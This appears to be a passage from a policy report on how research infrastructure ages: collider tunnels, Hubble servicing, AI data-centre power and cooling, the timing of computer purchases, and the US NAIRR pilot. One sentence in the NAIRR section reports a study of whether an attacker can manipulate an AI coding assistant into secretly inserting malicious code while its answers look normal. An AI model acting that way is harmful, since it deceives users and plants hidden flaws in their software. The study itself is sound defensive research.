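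Brookhaven had no such plan for ISABELLE's empty tunnel. Brookhaven Lab's *The long road from ISABELLE to RHIC* dates the first proposal for ISABELLE's successor, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), to 1984. RHIC collides heavy nuclei such as gold to study the quark–gluon plasma, a state in which the parts of protons and neutrons move freely. The laboratory considered RHIC very cost-effective because the tunnel already existed and older accelerators could supply the beams. Studying the plasma also required weaker magnets, with fields of about 3.5 tesla instead of the roughly 5 tesla that ISABELLE's final design needed and its builders struggled to reach.

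Still, reuse did not make RHIC quick to complete. Construction funding came in 1991 and the first successful run in 2000, 17 years after ISABELLE was cancelled. In 2020 the US Department of Energy chose Brookhaven as the site of the Electron-Ion Collider, which will collide electrons with protons and heavier nuclei. RHIC made its last collisions in early 2026, and the builders will keep much of its ion machinery and add an electron ring in the same tunnel.

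### The bending formula

The price of a fixed tunnel is easy to calculate. A magnetic field pushes a moving proton sideways and bends its path into a circle. The force is *evB*, where *e* is the proton's charge, *v* its speed and *B* the strength of the field. Keeping a particle of momentum *p* on a circle of radius *R* takes a force of *pv/R*. Setting the two equal gives *p = eBR*, which in particle physicists' units becomes

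p = 0.3 × B × R

with *p* in GeV/c, *B* in tesla and *R* in metres. At these speeds a proton's momentum in GeV/c is practically the same number as its energy in GeV. Rossi (2010) gives the same formula for the LHC with the energy in TeV and the radius in kilometres.

The radius in the formula is smaller than the tunnel's, because protons bend only inside the main magnets and travel straight between them. The LHC has 1,232 of these magnets, each 14.3 metres long, for a total of 17,618 metres of curve. Dividing by 2π gives a bending radius of 2,804 metres, the figure in CERN's parameter table. At the design field of 8.33 tesla, the formula gives 0.3 × 8.33 × 2,804, or about 7,000 GeV.

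Once the tunnel exists, *R* can hardly change, so the energy can rise only with the field. The LHC would have needed a ring 120 kilometres long with ordinary magnets, according to Hoist Magazine. Superconducting magnets made a shorter ring possible, but they fell short of the 10 tesla and 8.5 TeV per beam that CERN expected in 1986.

By the same formula, a 22-kilometre ring with proportionally tighter curves would have had a bending radius of about 2,300 metres and reached 5.8 TeV, so Schopper's extra 5 kilometres added about a fifth to the beam energy. Physicists did not need that extra energy to find the Higgs boson, which they discovered while the LHC was running at 3.5 and 4 TeV per beam. But nobody could have known that in 1981, when the Higgs might have been several times heavier.

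Doubling the LHC's energy in the same tunnel would take magnets of nearly 17 tesla. The niobium-titanium wire in the present magnets reaches its limit near 10. Niobium-tin can go higher, and CERN and an Austrian company reached 9.45 tesla with a niobium-tin test magnet in 1989. But the alloy is brittle and hard to wind into coils. A running collider will first use it in the LHC's next upgrade, about 40 years after that test, and only in the magnets that focus the beams before they collide. CERN had also planned a few 11-tesla bending magnets for the upgrade but dropped them. To reach much higher energies, CERN proposes a new tunnel about 91 kilometres around, which would hold an electron collider first and a proton collider decades later, as LEP's tunnel did.

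### Replacing parts in a planned shutdown

Most of the LHC stays in place during that upgrade. CERN switched the collider off on 29 June 2026 and will dismantle 1.2 kilometres of it, less than a twentieth of the ring. The rebuilt machine, the High-Luminosity LHC, should start in 2030 and produce collisions at up to ten times the rate of the original design. Brookhaven Lab (2026), which supplies magnets and detector parts, reported major milestones on both in July.

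The detectors change more than the ring does. Abbrescia, Affolder and colleagues (2015) explain why in *ECFA High Luminosity LHC Experiments Workshop*. Bunches of protons cross every 25 billionths of a second, and after the upgrade each crossing will produce around 140 collisions on average, perhaps 200. The old equipment in the central part of the detector, which records particle tracks, cannot match tracks to collisions when there are that many. Radiation would also have worn out several major components by then, and was expected to damage the insulation in the magnets nearest the collisions. One shutdown therefore deals with both wear and obsolescence. The caverns and much of the heavy outer structure of the detectors stay.

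Physicists cannot use the collider during the upgrade. CERN's *Long Shutdown 3* describes such stops as an integral part of an accelerator's life, particularly when its magnets run near absolute zero and take a long time to warm up and cool down. This one will last up to four years. Replacing a facility's contents can also be delayed as badly as building a new facility. The 2015 plan was to begin the shutdown at the end of 2022 and finish in at least 30 months, so the upgraded collider will open about five years behind that schedule.

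Much of the engineering work goes into fitting new equipment around an old tunnel. Zerlauth's *HL-LHC Baseline and Technical Coordination Committee summary* lists 137 formal engineering change requests by late 2024, although many had nothing to do with space. Engineers measured the height available for transport along the whole tunnel. The new magnets were too tall to install in some places without special supports. The cables would not fit through the three vertical shafts planned between each new gallery and the tunnel, so CERN added a fourth, partly to leave room for future needs.

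ATLAS's computers had to move too. The detector produces far more data than anyone can store, and a bank of servers previously chose which collisions to keep. Space and power were running short on the detector's site, so in November 2026 ATLAS finished moving 1,664 servers to another site on the ring. The servers still worked, and they now do the less demanding job of analysing collisions already recorded.

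### Servicing the Hubble telescope

NASA designed the Hubble Space Telescope so that astronauts could replace its instruments in orbit. The 2.4-metre mirror and the frame would stay in place, while the cameras and other instruments sat in separate bays, with rails, latches and electrical connectors that an astronaut could operate in thick gloves.

After the Hubble Space Telescope's launch in April 1990, its pictures came back blurred. The manufacturer had polished the main mirror very precisely to the wrong shape, about two thousandths of a millimetre too flat at the edge. Astronauts could not replace the mirror in orbit, but the error was so regular that optical engineers could calculate it and build the opposite error into smaller mirrors further along the light's path.

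In December 1993 astronauts from the space shuttle *Endeavour* swapped the main camera for a new one with the correction built in. They also gave up an instrument that measured rapid changes in brightness to make room for COSTAR, a box of small mirrors that corrected the light for the three remaining instruments. NASA had started building the replacement camera before the launch, as part of its ordinary plan to renew the instruments, so engineers only had to change some of the camera's optics. Without that plan the repair would have taken much longer.

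Astronauts visited four more times, the last in 2009. By then every instrument had its own correction, so they replaced COSTAR with a new spectrograph, which splits light into its colours. The telescope's last set of instruments was far more capable than its first, although the mirror collected the same amount of light as in 1990.

Hubble's instrument bays are useful only if someone can reach them. Every visit needed a shuttle flight costing hundreds of millions of dollars, and NASA has not replaced an instrument since it retired the shuttles in 2011. The same method would not have worked for the James Webb telescope, which is too far away for astronauts to visit.

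### Power, cooling and floors for AI chips

In a computing centre the machine meets its housing at the rack, a cabinet about 60 centimetres wide that holds the chips. If racks kept roughly the same needs from one machine generation to the next, a centre could roll the old ones out and the new ones in. For AI chips they have not. These are approximate maximum figures for systems from Nvidia, the largest supplier:

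| System | Launched | AI chips per rack | Power per rack | Cooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGX A100 | 2020 | 32 | 26 kW | Air |
| DGX H100 | 2022 | 32 | 41 kW | Air |
| GB200 NVL72 | 2024 | 72 | 120 kW | Mostly liquid |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 2026 | 72 | 200 kW | Liquid |

The first two rows assume a dense arrangement of four eight-chip servers per rack, and many centres fitted fewer. In March 2025 Nvidia also announced a 600 kW rack for 2027. The company packs chips this tightly because they exchange data much faster over very short cables, which lets a 72-chip rack work almost as one large chip.

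A hall designed for 41 kW racks is hard to use for 120 kW ones even if its total power supply is large enough. With 1 megawatt for computing, it can run 24 of the older racks or eight of the newer ones, which would leave two thirds of the rack positions empty. Cooling is the bigger obstacle. Removing 120 kW with air that warms by 15°C takes about 6.6 cubic metres of air per second, which is a wind of 5 metres per second through the whole front of the cabinet. About 3 litres of water per second, warming by 10°C, would remove the same heat, but an older hall has no pipes to the racks. Each 120 kW rack also puts about 1.4 tonnes on less than a square metre of floor, which an older raised floor may not hold.

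Owners can work around some of this. Nvidia sells air-cooled eight-chip servers of the 2024 generation that draw about 14 kW each, so an older hall can take two or three to a rack, though without the fast links between 72 chips. *The infrastructure powering IBM's Gen AI model development* (2024) describes a harder case, in which IBM wanted to put a large AI cluster in an existing site that had about half the necessary power and cooling, spread over three rooms. Its engineers modelled the rooms in software and sealed gaps in the racks to stop hot air flowing back. They then bypassed the backup batteries and duplicate circuits, which raised the available power by about 70%. This probably makes sense for training a model, since a run that loses power can restart from its last saved copy, but it would be too risky for a hospital's records system.

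Refitting is possible, though it costs money. Adshead (2026), in *nLighten completes £15m refurbishment of Bristol ‘edge’ datacentre*, reports that the owner of an older commercial building doubled its potential power for AI to 1.2 megawatts. That is enough for ten racks of the 2024 type.

### Two public machines and their buildings

Isambard-AI, the UK's largest public AI computer, is a few miles away. Its designers avoided the problem of old buildings by housing it in prefabricated modules, which lorries brought to a car park on a science park (McIntosh-Smith, Alam and Woods, *Isambard-AI*, 2024). The plot measures about 550 square metres and had up to 5 megawatts of power. A conventional building could not have been ready in time.

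The first module was meant for another computer, Isambard 3, with conventional processors and up to 55 kW per rack. Its maker, HPE, modified it to also take a liquid-cooled cabinet of 168 AI chips. The main machine is denser, with 12 cabinets that each hold 440 chips and can draw up to 400 kW. Together they can draw 4.8 MW, almost all the power the site had. The cooling loop accepts water as warm as 32°C, so the designers expected Bristol's outdoor air to be cool enough to do without chillers 98% of the time.

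The team expected the computer to run for five or six years and did not try to make its modular building last for decades. They noted that owners commonly reuse such modules for something else after five to ten years. Olson (2026) visited the computer for *Why Did Britain Spend $300 Million on a Single Computer?* and found it in a dark room half the size of a tennis court, running at more than 90% of capacity. The team now wants to build a larger successor in the field opposite, where it has secured access to ten times as much power. If it gets the money, it will keep the staff and the site but not the room.

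A limit like the bending formula applies to computers. A computer's speed is its power draw multiplied by the number of operations it performs per joule. Isambard-AI performs about 21 billion billion low-precision operations a second on 5 megawatts, or roughly 4 trillion per joule. With the power fixed, speed can rise only as fast as the chips become more efficient. Chips that did twice as much per joule would double the speed in the same car park. A tenfold increase within a few years would also require more electricity, so the Bristol team looked for it.

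Edinburgh's Advanced Computing Facility is the better test of durable housing because it is 50 years old. According to EPCC (2026), the University of Edinburgh's supercomputing centre, the original building opened in October 1976 to house a single large computer. It later became a regional office for the brewer Guinness, then a studio for virtual reality research, and reopened as a computing centre in 2005.

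Since then, new national supercomputers have kept forcing the university to build:

- In 2008 it added a plant room to cool an expansion of HECToR.
- In 2011 ARCHER needed a new computer room and another plant room.
- In 2019 and 2020 builders altered both of those for ARCHER2.
- In December 2020 the site gained a fourth computer room, for a regional data service, and a new electricity supply of 30 megavolt-amperes, enough for at most 30 megawatts.

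The fourth room is now getting the next national supercomputer. Builders are extending it to raise its power capacity from 6 megawatts to 30, of which the computer can use 24. Cooling and electrical equipment take up about 70% of the building. EPCC's *AI Minister marks milestone on supercomputer build* (2026) reports that builders finished the steel frame in September 2026, but EPCC does not expect to know who will supply the computer until early 2027. The designers therefore had to settle the power and cooling before they knew which machine would go in, which is the second view in practice. They could guess that it would resemble the large GPU systems that other European countries were installing. They also relied on Scotland's cold climate for much of the cooling, but Iskandar, who interned at EPCC, found in *Early careers support at EPCC* (2026) that the heatwaves of 2026 made this challenging.

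### Does AI housing age as fast as the chips?

These histories support a serious objection to the second view. A 40-year-old tunnel can still hold a world-leading collider, but a five-year-old computing hall may be unable to hold the newest racks. If the building needs replacing nearly as often as the chips, there is little long-lived housing to invest in.

The objection is about right for the room and its cooling plant. Edinburgh's third computer room served two national machines over 15 years, with alterations between them. Within six years, its fourth room was only a fifth of the size needed. Bristol's module will probably serve one machine. These cases suggest that the 25 years given in the table of typical lifetimes near the start of this report is too long for an AI centre's cooling and electrical equipment, and that ten years with a major refit is closer.

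It is wrong about the site. Edinburgh's 2020 electricity supply was five times what the new room then needed, and EPCC cites that supply as one reason the government could put the next national machine there. Bristol got Isambard-AI in 2023 largely because it already had a plot with 5 megawatts available when the government was looking for a site that could be ready quickly. In both cases the land, grid connection and experienced team lasted, and a centre can keep those through several rebuilds.

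AI centres also have less control over the interface than physicists do. CERN designs the tunnel and decides what goes into it, and NASA set the dimensions of Hubble's instrument bays and required every instrument team to meet them. A public computing centre buys racks from suppliers, which change the format when it suits their largest customers, so it cannot guarantee that the next rack will fit its hall. For example, Nvidia plans to supply its 600 kW racks with 800-volt direct current, while existing halls distribute alternating current at lower voltages. Liquid cooling may make later changes easier, because a hall that already has pipes can, within limits, increase the flow of water instead of installing a new cooling system.

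Long-lived housing also saves less money in AI than in physics. The European plan for 200,000 superchips budgeted €18 billion for the chips and their connections and €6.5 billion for buildings, cooling and power equipment. If the housing lasted for only one set of chips, each generation would cost €24.5 billion. If it lasted for two, the cost per generation would fall by 13%, and if it lasted for five, by 21%. Keeping up with denser racks would use up part of those savings.

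The better argument for housing is that it saves time, because a centre with land and spare power can order chips when it needs them without first waiting for a substation. That favours paying early for a large electricity supply, which does not depend on the design of the next rack, and leaving the pipes and cabling inside the hall until the supplier is known. Oversizing wastes money if the next machine never comes, as happened with the tunnels in Texas, but unused grid capacity is much easier to pass on to someone else than an empty tunnel.

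An evaluation facility needs far less power, and its durable part is mostly software. If every test runs through the same program, staff can add a new model without rewriting the tests, and retire a test that has become too easy without changing anything else. But the program can limit which tests the facility can run later, much as the 3.7-metre tunnel limited what could be installed in it. A program that sends a model a question and marks the answer can handle thousands of different questions, but it can't test an AI agent that works for a day on a computer of its own. A facility built around that program would have had to rebuild it once agents arrived.

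## Third view: buy late, in stages, and replace often

A centre that has secured its land and electricity still has to decide when to buy the computers. Supporters of the third view would buy them as late as possible, in several batches, and retire each batch once something much better is on sale. They rely on a long-running trend known as Moore's law. In its popular version, the computing power that a given sum buys doubles every 18 months, so anyone who waits gets a faster machine for the same money. The drawback is that some research doesn't happen while the centre waits.

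### The waiting rule

*The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, 1999) calculates how long a buyer should wait. The paper, by five astronomers at the University of Arizona, is partly a joke, but its mathematics is sound.

Suppose a calculation would take *N* months on the best computer that the budget buys today. If the buyer waits *s* months, the computer on sale by then is 2^(s/18) times as fast, so the calculation finishes after

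T = s + N × 2^(−s/18)

months, counted from today. Each extra month of waiting adds a month to the first term and takes something off the second. The saving is largest at the start and shrinks as the run gets shorter, so the best moment to buy is when one more month of waiting would save exactly one month of running. Setting the derivative of *T* to zero gives 2^(s/18) = N/26, and therefore

s = 26 × ln(N/26)

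The 26 is 18/ln 2, the number of months in which computing power per pound grows by a factor of e, or about 2.7.

Gottbrath and colleagues give the example of a calculation that would take 41.2 months on a current computer. The best plan is to wait 12 months and buy a computer 1.6 times as fast, which finishes the calculation in 26 months. The result arrives after 38 months, 3.25 months sooner than if the researchers had started at once. A longer calculation calls for a longer wait, but the run itself still takes 26 months. If a calculation would take less than 26 months today, the researchers should start immediately.

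The chemist Daan Frenkel reached the same threshold by imagining a race (Frenkel 2012, *Simulations*). One group starts at once on the most powerful computer available, while a rival waits for a faster one. The rival can win only if the calculation would take the first group more than 2.17 years (26 months). Frenkel concluded that it is not useful to buy a computer for a calculation that would take several years, and added that Moore's law is an extrapolation that will fail at some point.

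Almost nothing that AI researchers do comes near the threshold. METR's evaluations could in theory finish in about a day, retraining an open-weight model often takes hours or days, and even the largest companies train a new model in months. For any single experiment of this kind, buying now is better. If the trend slows, the case for buying now gets stronger, because the threshold is always 1.44 times the doubling time. It is 35 months if computing per pound doubles every two years, and 52 months if it doubles every three.

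But the rule applies only to the finishing date of a single job. A public centre buys machines for thousands of short jobs, most of which nobody has thought of yet. A researcher who has an idea in year five can't use the machine's idle hours from year one, and by then the machine is old.

### Splitting a purchase

Suppose a centre has a fixed budget and wants six years of computing. It can spend everything now, or half now and half after two years. One unit of computing is the work done in a year by the machines the whole budget would buy today.

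| | Units a year, years 1–2 | Units a year, years 3–6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything now | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Half now, half later; computing per pound doubles in two years | 0.5 | 1.5 | 7 |
| Half now, half later; price per unit of performance rises 50% | 0.5 | 0.83 | 4.3 |

In the second row, the money the centre kept back buys as much as the whole budget would buy today, so the total rises from 6 to 7. But users have half the capacity for the first two years, and the running total doesn't catch up with the single purchase until the end of year four. A project that needs a full-size machine has to wait for the second batch. That batch is only four years old at the end and probably has some useful life left.

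In the third row, prices rise, and the centre gets over a quarter less computing than if it had spent everything at the start. It would get less even if prices held steady, because the second batch runs for only four of the six years. The centre breaks even only if computing per pound rises by half in two years, or about 22% a year.

Planners shouldn't try to maximise the total anyway. With a two-year doubling, they would get the largest total, about 8.5 units, by spending nothing for three years and then spending everything. No research programme could work like that, since people use early results to decide what to do later.

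An evaluation facility faces a similar choice about its test sets. If staff write all the tests two years before opening, many could be too easy by the time anyone uses them, so it makes sense to pay for tests in batches. But later tests will probably cost more, because more capable models need longer tasks, so the facility has to budget for rising prices.

### How CERN bought computers for the LHC

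CERN had good reason to expect that it would get more computing power for its money by buying later. Physicists first estimated LEP's computing needs in 1983, six years before the collider started. *The LHC Computing Review* (Bethke 2001) reports that by the time LEP closed in 2000, CERN had about 1,000 times as much computing power on a constant budget. That is an improvement of about 50% a year for 17 years.

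For the LHC, CERN set up a committee called PASTA to forecast the prices of processors, disks and tapes. It reported in 1996 and 1999, and CERN used its third report, from February 2003, for a new cost model (Foster 2003, *GTA Achievements*). The main plan for the collider's computing, *Report of the Steering Group of the LHC Computing Review* (Bethke, Calvetti and colleagues 2001), drew on the 1999 report. The plan put the price of a unit of processor speed at 190 francs in 2001 and forecast a fall to 9.40 francs by 2007. On those figures, the processors for CERN's own computing centre would have cost nearly 490 million francs in 2001, but about 38 million if bought between 2005 and 2007.

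Bethke and colleagues compared the forecast with what CERN had paid for PCs from 1997 to 2000 and found that the two matched well. They trusted the forecast to within 10–20% until the end of 2003, but thought the error after that was probably too large for accurate financial planning. So they kept the plan flexible and proposed making new estimates once a prototype had run.

The collider was due to start in 2006. CERN planned to install 30% of the computing capacity in 2005, reach 60% in 2006 and complete it in 2007. It spread the purchases mainly for practical convenience and to keep the funding profile realistic, so this is only partly a case of buying in stages to get a better price. But the planners also calculated that delaying the whole schedule by a year would cut the investment by about 30%. The prototype followed the third view more closely, with spending of 3 million francs in each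 of the first two years and 12 million in the third, because adding most of the capacity last kept the cost down.

CERN also asked its member states for money in stages. Its own services would need about 52 million francs for research and development in 2001–04 and another 118 million for the first full system in 2005–07, and at first it asked only for the 2001–04 money.

CERN planned to buy computers late, but it began preparing the building early. *Computing Fabric Overview and Status* (Panzer-Steindel, 2003) reports that CERN's engineers recognised in 1999 that the computer centre would run short of power and space. They planned a new substation and a refit that would raise the power supply from 0.8 megawatts to 2.5 by 2008, with the building ready for the main installation in January 2006. Any further increase would take three years. By late 2003 the LHC's start had slipped, and CERN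 expected to buy at least 2,600 processor servers between 2006 and 2008. The LHC's delays were expensive in most respects, but they gave computers more time to get cheaper before CERN bought them.

The DOE/NSF U.S. LHC Program Office noted that the American groups in ATLAS were buying their equipment later than those in CMS, which gave the ATLAS groups "some Moore's law advantage in final capacity". But the CMS groups' prototypes were already simulating collisions for their users while the ATLAS groups waited.

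### When the price stopped falling

CERN's forecasts of how fast computing would get cheaper became more pessimistic. Meinhard and Panzer-Steindel (2016), in *Computing Progress and Technology Options*, reported that the doubling time had stretched from 18 months to three years or more. They attributed the prices CERN paid more to finance and markets than to technology, at a time when Intel made 99% of server processors. Meinhard (2018), in *LHC Computing Challenges*, expected improvements of 15–20% a year. The official planning figures in Letts and Di Girolamo (2025), *WLCG Technical Coordination*, are 10% a year for processors and tape and 5% for disks. Each has a margin of 5 percentage points either way, so disks might not get cheaper at all.

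A budget that buys 50% more capacity each year will buy 7.6 times as much after five years, compared with 1.6 times for one that buys 10% more each year. Sciabà (2024), in *Hardware Technology Trends in HEP Computing*, reported that if budgets stayed flat, ATLAS and CMS would need prices to fall by 15% a year even in their most optimistic plans for the upgraded collider. If prices fell by 10% a year instead, the experiments would be about a fifth short of the capacity they need after five years.

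The Worldwide LHC Computing Grid, which connects the centres that process the collider's data, lists this as a formal risk. Its *Technology Evolution Insufficient* describes the danger that costs fall much less than expected, or that markets drive them instead of technology. The plan is to make the software more efficient, stay flexible about hardware and, if necessary, have the experiments drop some of their physics. None of these responses changes when centres buy, which makes sense, because waiting only saves money while prices are falling.

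Hardware prices rose in 2026. The Flatiron Institute, a research centre in New York, ordered equipment for $6.5 million in September 2025, according to *Sustainable Computing in an Era of Rising Hardware Costs* (Atzori, Fisk and Girone, 2026). The manufacturer cancelled the order to avoid a loss, offered the same equipment for $13 million in February, and asked for $19 million three weeks later. Signed contracts did not fully protect buyers either. *AI server makers hike prices up to 45%* (Ferreira, 2026) reported in November that server makers were raising prices months after contracts were signed. AI companies were buying most of the world's memory chips, and scientific users were too small to influence the market.

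The computing centres that fared best had bought early. CC-IN2P3's *Retour HEPiX printemps @Lisbonne* (2026), a French account of a meeting of physics computing centres, mentions an "existential threat" to flat budgets but expects processors to be manageable because most sites had bought theirs the year before. Storage was the critical problem. The LHC's long shutdown, which began in the summer, also spared its planners from buying much at the worst moment. Both cases reflect good timing rather than good forecasting. Sciabà had warned in 2024 that predictions were extremely difficult beyond one or two years, and a public AI centre planning a second batch of chips usually looks further ahead than that.

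Even without a price shock, splitting a purchase now gains little. Atzori and colleagues put the yearly improvement at 15% for conventional processors and 25% for GPUs. At those rates and steady prices, the split purchase in the table yields 5.6 units with conventional processors and 6.1 with GPUs, against 6 for buying everything at once. AI work may do better, because manufacturers are improving the low-precision arithmetic it uses much faster than the high-precision arithmetic that physicists need. But an advantage of a few per cent would not justify two years at half capacity. A centre might still split its order as insurance against paying for everything at a bad moment, as long as it doesn't budget for extra computing.

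Slower improvement also weakens the case for replacing machines often. In the 2001 plan, CERN expected to replace servers after three years. Centres now usually keep conventional servers for five or six years, which Atzori and colleagues explain by comparing purchase and running costs. A server that costs 10,000 francs uses about 2,450 francs of electricity and cooling a year, so after four years it has cost as much to run as to buy. If the purchase price doubles, that takes eight years, and they suggest keeping conventional servers for eight to ten. Centres usually replace GPUs after three or four years, partly because Nvidia's longest warranty is 39 months and partly because older ones may be slow and unsuitable for new work.

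### Overlapping machine generations

A centre that buys in stages runs machines of different ages at the same time. In 2003 CERN's main cluster had two or three generations of hardware side by side, with smaller clusters for testing what came next. Bethke and colleagues planned to continue this way, adding new processors and replacing the oldest each year, and to spend about the cost of the original system every three years of operation. Mixed hardware suits particle physics because each collision is a separate calculation, so slow old servers and fast new ones can work on different collisions at the same time.

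Supercomputing centres can't do this as easily. Their largest jobs use thousands of chips that constantly exchange data, and one slow group holds up the rest. They usually buy a complete machine and keep the previous one running while users move. Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee opened Summit in 2018 and kept it until late 2024, well after its successor, Frontier, had opened to researchers. The overlap takes extra electricity, floor space and maintenance, but it gives engineers time to repair the new machine's early faults. Without an overlap, any delay to the new machine leaves researchers without one, as the gap after the UK's ARCHER2 shows.

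The American supercomputer Aurora was due in 2018 but did not open to researchers until January 2025. The US Department of Energy ordered it from Intel in 2015 for Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago. It was to have a peak speed of 180 petaflops (a petaflop is a million billion calculations a second) and use a new Intel processor called Knights Hill. Intel dropped Knights Hill in 2017, and the department and Intel redesigned Aurora around GPUs that Intel had yet to develop, with a target of over 1,000 petaflops in 2021. Those chips were late too, and engineers finished installing them in 2023. A few months before Aurora opened, Sciabà described its GPU model as "already old".

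Aurora's peak speed is about 2,000 petaflops, eleven times the original plan, under a contract worth roughly two and a half times as much. The department ordered the machine three years ahead around a processor that nobody had made, much as Brookhaven had committed to ISABELLE before it had working magnets, and then did the same with the GPUs. A supporter of late buying could call the faster machine a good result of waiting, but the department hadn't planned to wait. Argonne's researchers kept working during the delay because the laboratory had other machines, including Theta, which came from the same 2015 deal, and Polaris, a smaller system with Nvidia chips that opened in 2022.

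The successor to LUMI, a European supercomputer in Kajaani, Finland, should open to users in 2027, about five years after LUMI did. UT HPC's *Estonia Secures Continued Access to World-Class Supercomputing Through Next-Generation LUMI* (2026) reports that the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, which buys supercomputers for Europe, has signed a €387.8 million contract with the French company Bull for the new machine, LUMI-AI, which will go into the same data centre. It should have ten times LUMI's capacity for AI but less than twice its capacity for traditional simulation. If the buyers had committed to ten years of equipment when they ordered LUMI, they could not have shifted the balance so far towards AI. Users will avoid a gap in service only if LUMI keeps running until LUMI-AI works reliably.

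### Staff time and software

Critics of frequent replacement object that engineers have to install and test each new machine and researchers have to adapt their programs to it, so if a new one arrives every year they may never finish. This objection would be decisive if a centre replaced everything every year, but a centre can buy every year without doing that. In CERN's plan, each server stayed for at least three years, and only part of the cluster changed at a time.

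The staff time needed for frequent replacement depends mainly on how much the new machines differ from the old ones. CERN kept its cluster simple, with one main operating system and a second for development, and used automatic tools to install and configure 1,500 computers. Panzer-Steindel reported that CERN staff had put one security fix on all the machines in the main computing service within an hour of its release. Under these conditions, replacing a PC with a faster one took little staff time.

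Changing the type of machine takes much more work. In 2000 the LHC experiments were moving from the old programming language Fortran to newer methods, and their core software teams had 64 of the 92 people they needed, a shortage that Bethke and colleagues considered extremely alarming. Researchers preparing for Aurora had to adapt to GPUs after Intel dropped the processor they had expected. Atzori and colleagues recommend libraries that let one program run on several kinds of chip, so that physicists can buy whichever is cheapest. Writing programs this way takes more work at the start, but a centre that expects to buy several times has more reason to do it.

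AI researchers are in an easier position for now. Most of them write in PyTorch, a free software library that handles much of the chip-specific detail, and programs written for one generation of Nvidia chips usually run on the next with modest changes. A centre that stays with Nvidia can therefore buy in stages without much rewriting. But relying on one supplier gives it less bargaining power when prices rise, which is also when staged buying works least well.

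Staff time can also be worth more than new equipment. CERN's *Technology Tracking* gives the example of virtualisation, which runs several separate systems on one server. It initially used 20% of the processors' capacity, and engineers cut that to 5% with considerable effort. The same machines then provided about 19% more usable computing, nearly as much as two years of improvement at the 10% a year that LHC planners now assume. A small public centre with a few engineers would probably do better to buy every two or three years and leave its engineers time for this sort of work.

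## Fourth view: rent capacity instead of owning it

A small public centre could also rent computers instead of buying them. Many cloud computing companies rent out AI chips by the hour over the internet, and a government can buy this time and share it among researchers.

Renting appeals to planners mainly because the supplier, not the centre, is left with the old chips when a better one comes out. Suppliers can handle this more easily because they have many kinds of customers. A chip too slow for training large models may still be good enough to run a shop's customer service chatbot, whereas a university could offer it only to its own researchers, who would rather have a new one. The supplier includes this risk in its hourly price, so the centre pays for it gradually instead of taking a sudden loss.

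Renting is also quick, because the building, substation and chips already exist. The amount rented can also follow demand. For example, if testing a model takes about a day of computing, as METR estimates, a facility that evaluates 20 open-weight models a year would use its own chips about one day in 18. It would do much better to rent chips for those 20 days.

### The NAIRR pilot

The main example is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), an NSF programme that gives American researchers and teachers access to other organisations' computers, data and AI models. Its organisers mostly brought together existing capacity, so it is a fair test of how far a government can get without building a large machine for the purpose. It isn't a pure case of renting, because companies donated their share and some of the computers are public supercomputers.

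Planning for NAIRR took three years. Congress asked for a study in a 2020 law, and a task force of 12 experts worked on it from June 2021 until early 2023. The pilot then launched faster than anyone could have built a computing centre. An order from President Biden in October 2023 gave NSF 90 days to start it, according to the agency's *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators*. It opened in January 2024 with contributions from 11 federal agencies and 25 private partners, as FedScoop's *National Science Foundation rolls out NAIRR pilot with industry, agency support* reports.

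NSF publishes a list of what each partner offered. These are some of the entries:

| Partner | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Nvidia | $30 million, of which $24 million is time on its cloud service |
| Microsoft | $20 million in cloud credits, plus access to advanced models |
| OpenAI | Up to $1 million in credits for research on safety, evaluations and effects on society |
| Amazon Web Services | Cloud credits for at least 20 research projects |
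| Anthropic | Access to its Claude model for 10 researchers working on climate change |
| Department of Energy | Time on the Summit supercomputer and on experimental AI machines |
| National Institutes of Health | Medical data and the computing platforms that hold it |

Nvidia and Microsoft together pledged $50 million, about half of all private contributions, which *Pushing the boundaries of AI development* (Dempsey, 2026) puts at roughly $100 million. Dempsey works for Red Hat, a software company that takes part in NAIRR. The dollar figures are probably generous, since a company that donates cloud time tends to value it at the price a customer would pay, not at what it costs to provide.

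Summit illustrates the case for renting. Oak Ridge switched it off in late 2024, less than a year after the NAIRR pilot began, and the pilot carried on with other machines. A programme that owned only Summit would have had to close or find the money for a replacement.

The pilot has four parts. One supports research projects, another supports teaching, and a third helps researchers share data, software and models. The fourth, NAIRR Secure, handles sensitive data. Dempsey describes the result as several different pilots instead of one central design. This made coordination harder, but she thinks it was worth it because the variety of systems keeps researchers from depending on a single supplier.

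The NAIRR pilot had given resources to more than 150 projects by late 2024 and to over 400 research teams and educators by mid-2025. After two and a half years the count was about 900, according to *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem with the Launch of the NSF NAIRR Operations* (Bruch, 2026). These counts don't all measure the same thing, and NSF gives "over 800 research projects" for much the same period, but the pilot clearly grew fast without anyone waiting for a new building.

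Some of the projects are safety research. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* describes a team at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette that tested whether an attacker could manipulate an AI coding assistant into inserting hidden malicious code while its answers still looked normal. Another project, the National Deep Inference Fabric at Northeastern University, lets researchers study what happens inside large language models. It runs partly on DeltaAI, a supercomputer at a university centre in Illinois, so even within NAIRR some of the most relevant safety work relies on a public-sector machine.

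Donated computing also turned out to need paid staff. By the time about 340 projects had received awards, NSF had spent $30 million and companies had contributed another $80 million in kind, according to UIDP, an American association of universities and companies. Some of NSF's money pays for people who help researchers use what the companies gave. UC San Diego's *San Diego Supercomputer Center Receives NSF Grant to Enable AI Research* describes a December 2024 grant for staff to support research groups on Nvidia's cloud service. OpenMined, a nonprofit NAIRR partner that makes software for analysing private data, reports in *Two Years In* that "simply listing resources on a portal is not enough" and that researchers need training and continuing help.

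### The Operations Center and what is still undecided

The pilot was due to expire in January 2026, according to Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure* (2026). NSF is now turning it into a permanent programme. On 1 September 2026 the San Diego Supercomputer Center announced that it had won $35 million over five years to set up a NAIRR Operations Center with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The center will run a single website for applications, train and support users, coordinate the organisations that supply computing, and set up a forum where users can say what they need. The programme began under a Democratic president and has continued under the Trump administration, whose AI Action Plan had recommended the center.

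NSF's call for bids, *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), rules out paying the center to buy or run the machines that researchers use, or to hold competitions to choose them. The award's $7 million a year pays mainly for staff, software and coordination. Somebody else has to supply the machines, and the private contributions that NSF lists are commitments from the pilot phase.

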